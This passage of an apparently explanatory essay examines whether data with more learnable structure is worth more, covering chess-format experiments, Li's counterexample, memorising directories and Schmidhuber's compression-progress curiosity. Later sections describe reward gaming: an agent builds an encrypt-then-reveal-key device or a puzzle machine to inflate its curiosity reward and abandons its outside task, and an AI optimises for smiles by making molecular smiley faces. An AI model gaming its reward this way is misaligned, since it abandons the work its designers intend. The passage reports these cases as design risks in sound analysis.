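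For 92% of participants, at least one of the new models fitted better than the earlier one with its fixed window of 15 guesses. That figure overstates the new models' advantage, because it comes from choosing the best of many models after the fact. People differed widely, mainly in how much weight they gave to the variance and to its change. Of the four weights, only the one on variance correlated with how much a person improved, at 0.21.

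## Is data with more learnable structure always worth more?

A signal can identify learnable data perfectly and still select data that teaches the learner things it will never use. Most researchers so far have asked whether a source can be learned and used the answer to judge whether it is worth learning, which sometimes works well.

### The same games in a different order

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. When the moves come first, the position adds no new information, because it can be worked out from the moves and the rules. When the position comes first, the model has to predict moves that could have led to it, which is harder.

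Models trained on chess data with the board first had higher loss than those trained on the other format. The estimated epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract, was also higher. These models were better at judging which player a position favoured and about equally good at chess puzzles. A developer who chose the format with the lower loss would therefore have ended up with models that were worse at judging positions.

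The order in which data is presented can matter a great deal to a learner with limited computing power. Suppose each line of a dataset contains two random 1,024-bit prime numbers and their product. If the primes come first, a learner that can multiply predicts the product perfectly. If the product comes first, the learner would have to factor it to predict the first prime, so that prime looks random and adds about 1,000 bits to the loss. In Shannon's theory the order can't matter, because both versions contain the same information and an observer with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss on either.

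However, the harder order mostly adds apparent randomness in the prime example, whereas in the chess experiment it also gave the models more they could learn.

The chess result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and the benefit appeared on one of two tests. A model that always sees the board first also gets more practice at interpreting a complete position, which may have helped it judge positions regardless of how much structure it had learned overall. Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not a particular task needs that structure, and that it does not guarantee better results on that task.

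### A rich background and a rare cue

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case where a dataset's value does not follow from how much learnable structure it has. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means that the test data differs systematically from the training data.) Li separates three things that are easy to confuse. *Formal structure* is a quantity with an exact definition, such as epiplexity. An *operational proxy* is the number researchers compute using a particular network and training method. *Task-relevant structure* is the part of what a dataset teaches that helps with a given task.

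Li generated two datasets of 50,000 training sequences, each 64 tokens long. The first 58 tokens of a sequence are background, made of nested and repeating patterns. The last six contain a question about whether two symbols belong to the same hidden group. Dataset A has a very regular background, but only 10% of its questions have real answers and the rest have random ones. Dataset B has a much less regular background, and 95% of its questions have real answers.

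Li trained a small transformer to predict each dataset, then froze its weights and trained a simple classifier to read the answer to the question from the transformer's internal state. The test sequences had altered backgrounds, but the rule for the answers stayed the same.

The table shows three runs with different random seeds, followed by the averages of two control experiments. A positive number in the first column means Li's proxy for structure favoured A. The other columns are in percentage points, and a positive number there means the classifier was more accurate with B.

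| Experiment | Proxy, A minus B | Accuracy, B minus A | Same, using only questions with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.24 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Run 2 | 1.24 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| Run 3 | 1.22 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Only the backgrounds differ | 1.27 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Only the questions differ | −0.04 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The proxy favoured A in all three runs, but B gave better accuracy in two of them. In the first control experiment, the proxy still strongly favoured A although neither dataset had a reliable advantage on the task, so it was evidently responding to the background.

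The reason B did so much better is less clear. The description suggests that Li tested each model on questions generated with the same settings as its training data. If so, nine in ten of A's test questions had random answers, and no model could have scored more than about 55% on A's test, compared with about 97% on B's. The last column avoids this problem, but there A's classifier had only about 5,000 training examples, compared with about 47,500 for B's.

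The second control experiment also counts against the idea that better questions explain B's lead. The questions differed as much as in the main experiment, but B led by less than two points when the backgrounds were equal. Perhaps the transformer learned the hidden groups only when the questions were frequent *and* the background was simple. Whether two symbols share a group is an XOR of their groups. Networks often learn this kind of rule suddenly after a long plateau, so some runs may have ended before the network learned it.

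The bigger limitation is the proxy itself, which is essentially the lowest validation loss with its sign reversed. The formula also subtracts a term for network size, but this is tiny and identical for both datasets. The proxy would rank the source of all ones first among the four binary sources, even though there is almost nothing to learn from it. It would also give a higher score to the chess games with the board last. The usual quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which Li does not report. Dataset A may well have had the larger area too, but we can't determine this from the reported results.

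This criticism doesn't affect Li's theoretical argument, because the argument doesn't depend on which proxy we use. Suppose one dataset teaches only how to match brackets, another teaches only which symbols belong together, and some score ranks the first dataset higher. The second dataset is better for a task about groups of symbols. But the score doesn't depend on the task, so it gives the same ranking for that task as for one about brackets, and can't be right for both. Even the exact value of epiplexity has this limitation.

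The argument proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't establish how common they are. Li accepts that a general measure of structure can still predict performance when most of what a model learns from a dataset is needed for the task. This condition may be fairly common with ordinary text. But when Su and colleagues estimated epiplexity for five kinds of text, computer code ranked near the bottom, and a developer who wants a model to write programs will still need code.

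### Learning the telephone directory

The next objection concerns facts that follow no rule. A directory of 50,000 telephone numbers, each with seven random digits, contains about 1.2 million bits, or 23.3 bits per number. A learner that memorises 100 numbers a day reduces its total loss on the directory by about 2,300 bits a day for 500 days. Learning progress on the directory would stay high throughout, while progress on the noisy XOR source would end after a few hundred symbols.

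Schmidhuber's reward for compression avoids this problem by counting the model's length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a network that only memorises shortens the encoding of the data by about one bit for each bit it adds to its weights, so it gets no reward.

Repeated reading weakens this defence. If the learner's history contains the directory ten times, storing the numbers once saves the space the other nine copies would take. A compressor that can look back at its records gets this saving with one short rule for copying the earlier reading. A network that has to hold everything in its weights gets the saving gradually, as it memorises each number, so it can be rewarded for memorising over many days.

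Measuring progress on fresh samples, as self-prediction gain does, works better. Learning one person's number doesn't help predict the number of someone the learner hasn't looked up, so the gain would be zero once the learner knew the format. But a dictionary would fail the same test. Learning that *kichwa* means "head" barely helps a student guess the next entry, yet nobody can read Swahili without memorising thousands of such facts.

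However, a student tested on new Swahili *text* would show progress, because the same words recur. A telephone operator who dials numbers from the directory all day would also be right to memorise it. Whether arbitrary facts are worth memorising depends on what the learner will meet later, so we can't judge this from the source alone.

### Puzzles with a hidden key

An agent that can change its surroundings can also earn a reward for compression by setting up its own puzzles. Schmidhuber's theory does not rule this out, because he defines curiosity as a desire to create regular data as well as to discover it.

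At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI, expecting it to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected from the audience that the agent could make more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a stream of data and then reveals the key. He later described the exchange in the MIRI talk *AI Alignment*.

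Suppose the device picks a secret 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt a million 1s. The output looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with the key and a short decryption program, for a reward of nearly a million bits, compared with about 500 for finding the XOR rule in 1,000 bits of data. The device can repeat this with a new key as often as the agent likes. The device must choose each key itself and keep it hidden until the reveal, because a key the agent already knew would bring no progress.

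*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with a very similar objection that uses the output and seed of a pseudorandom generator. Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, the first few hundred bits of output and a short program that tries every seed already describe the whole stream, so learning the seed adds nothing.

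Computing time could also carry a small penalty, such as one extra bit each time the computation doubles in length. Trying 2²⁵⁶ keys would then add about 256 bits, and the key would be worth a few hundred bits at most. But no real agent could do that search. As Looks acknowledges, compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, and those are the agents vulnerable to the puzzle.

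Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an object most interesting when it lets the agent find a shorter description of what it already knows. They do not discuss this case, but their account seems to include a few hundred new bits that explain a million old ones.

Fresh samples solve this version of the problem. The next stream uses a new key, so the old key doesn't help predict it, and the loss stays at 1 bit per symbol. But the agent could build a machine that makes Schmidhuber's red boxes, each containing a new learnable pattern. As long as the machine kept producing new patterns, the agent would make real progress, confirmed on fresh samples from each box, but it might learn nothing that it or anyone else could use.

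This risk is small for a learner that selects from a fixed collection of text, because it can't create its own data and few documents contain both a long encrypted message and its key. The risk is greater when a model writes its own training problems, and it should grow as the model gets better at inventing them.

### Interest without usefulness

The most direct remedy is to specify what the learning is for. Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with a weight of zero for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or images of faces. Looks thinks human curiosity already works this way, which would explain why people care so much about faces and relationships. Target prediction gain, the fall in loss on the final task, applies the same idea to a training run. A learner that selected data by this signal would ignore the telephone directory and the puzzles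 unless the target contained them.

But someone has to choose the target, and a bad choice can bring the problem back. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to reward machines for making people happy, judged partly by their facial expressions. Smiles often accompany good outcomes, but an AI that optimised strongly for smiles might produce tiny molecular smiley faces. The paper doesn't mention compression, but the warning applies to any measurable target that usually, but not always, accompanies what its designers want. A learner that selects data to raise its score on one set of exam questions may learn little beyond those questions.

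A more modest reply is to use interest only to decide what to study, and to judge value by something else. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress, which an agent needs because it must choose what to study before it knows the result. To examine how far past progress can support this forecast, they consider an agent that tries longer and longer models of its data and records each drop in the total description length. For two standard assumptions about how the data arises, the chance of another drop roughly halves with every bit of model length added since the last drop. This estimate is rough, and for a string of a million bits it means little until the model has grown by well over 20 bits since the last drop.

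They also consider the objection that such a forecast ignores the content of the data. They answer that an experienced agent can use what it knows about a subject, expecting more progress from a mathematical proof, for example, than from a noisy recording. That should improve the forecast, but it would still predict only how much the agent will learn, not whether the proof is any use to it.

An agent can keep the two questions apart by adding a reward for learning to an outside reward, as VIME does, but its behavior then depends on the balance between them. If the agent gets one point for every 1,000 bits saved, an encrypted stream of a million bits earns it almost 1,000 points, and it will abandon a task that earns 10 points. Limiting the learning reward would prevent this, but forecasting progress more accurately would not, because the puzzle machine does provide the progress the agent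 expects.
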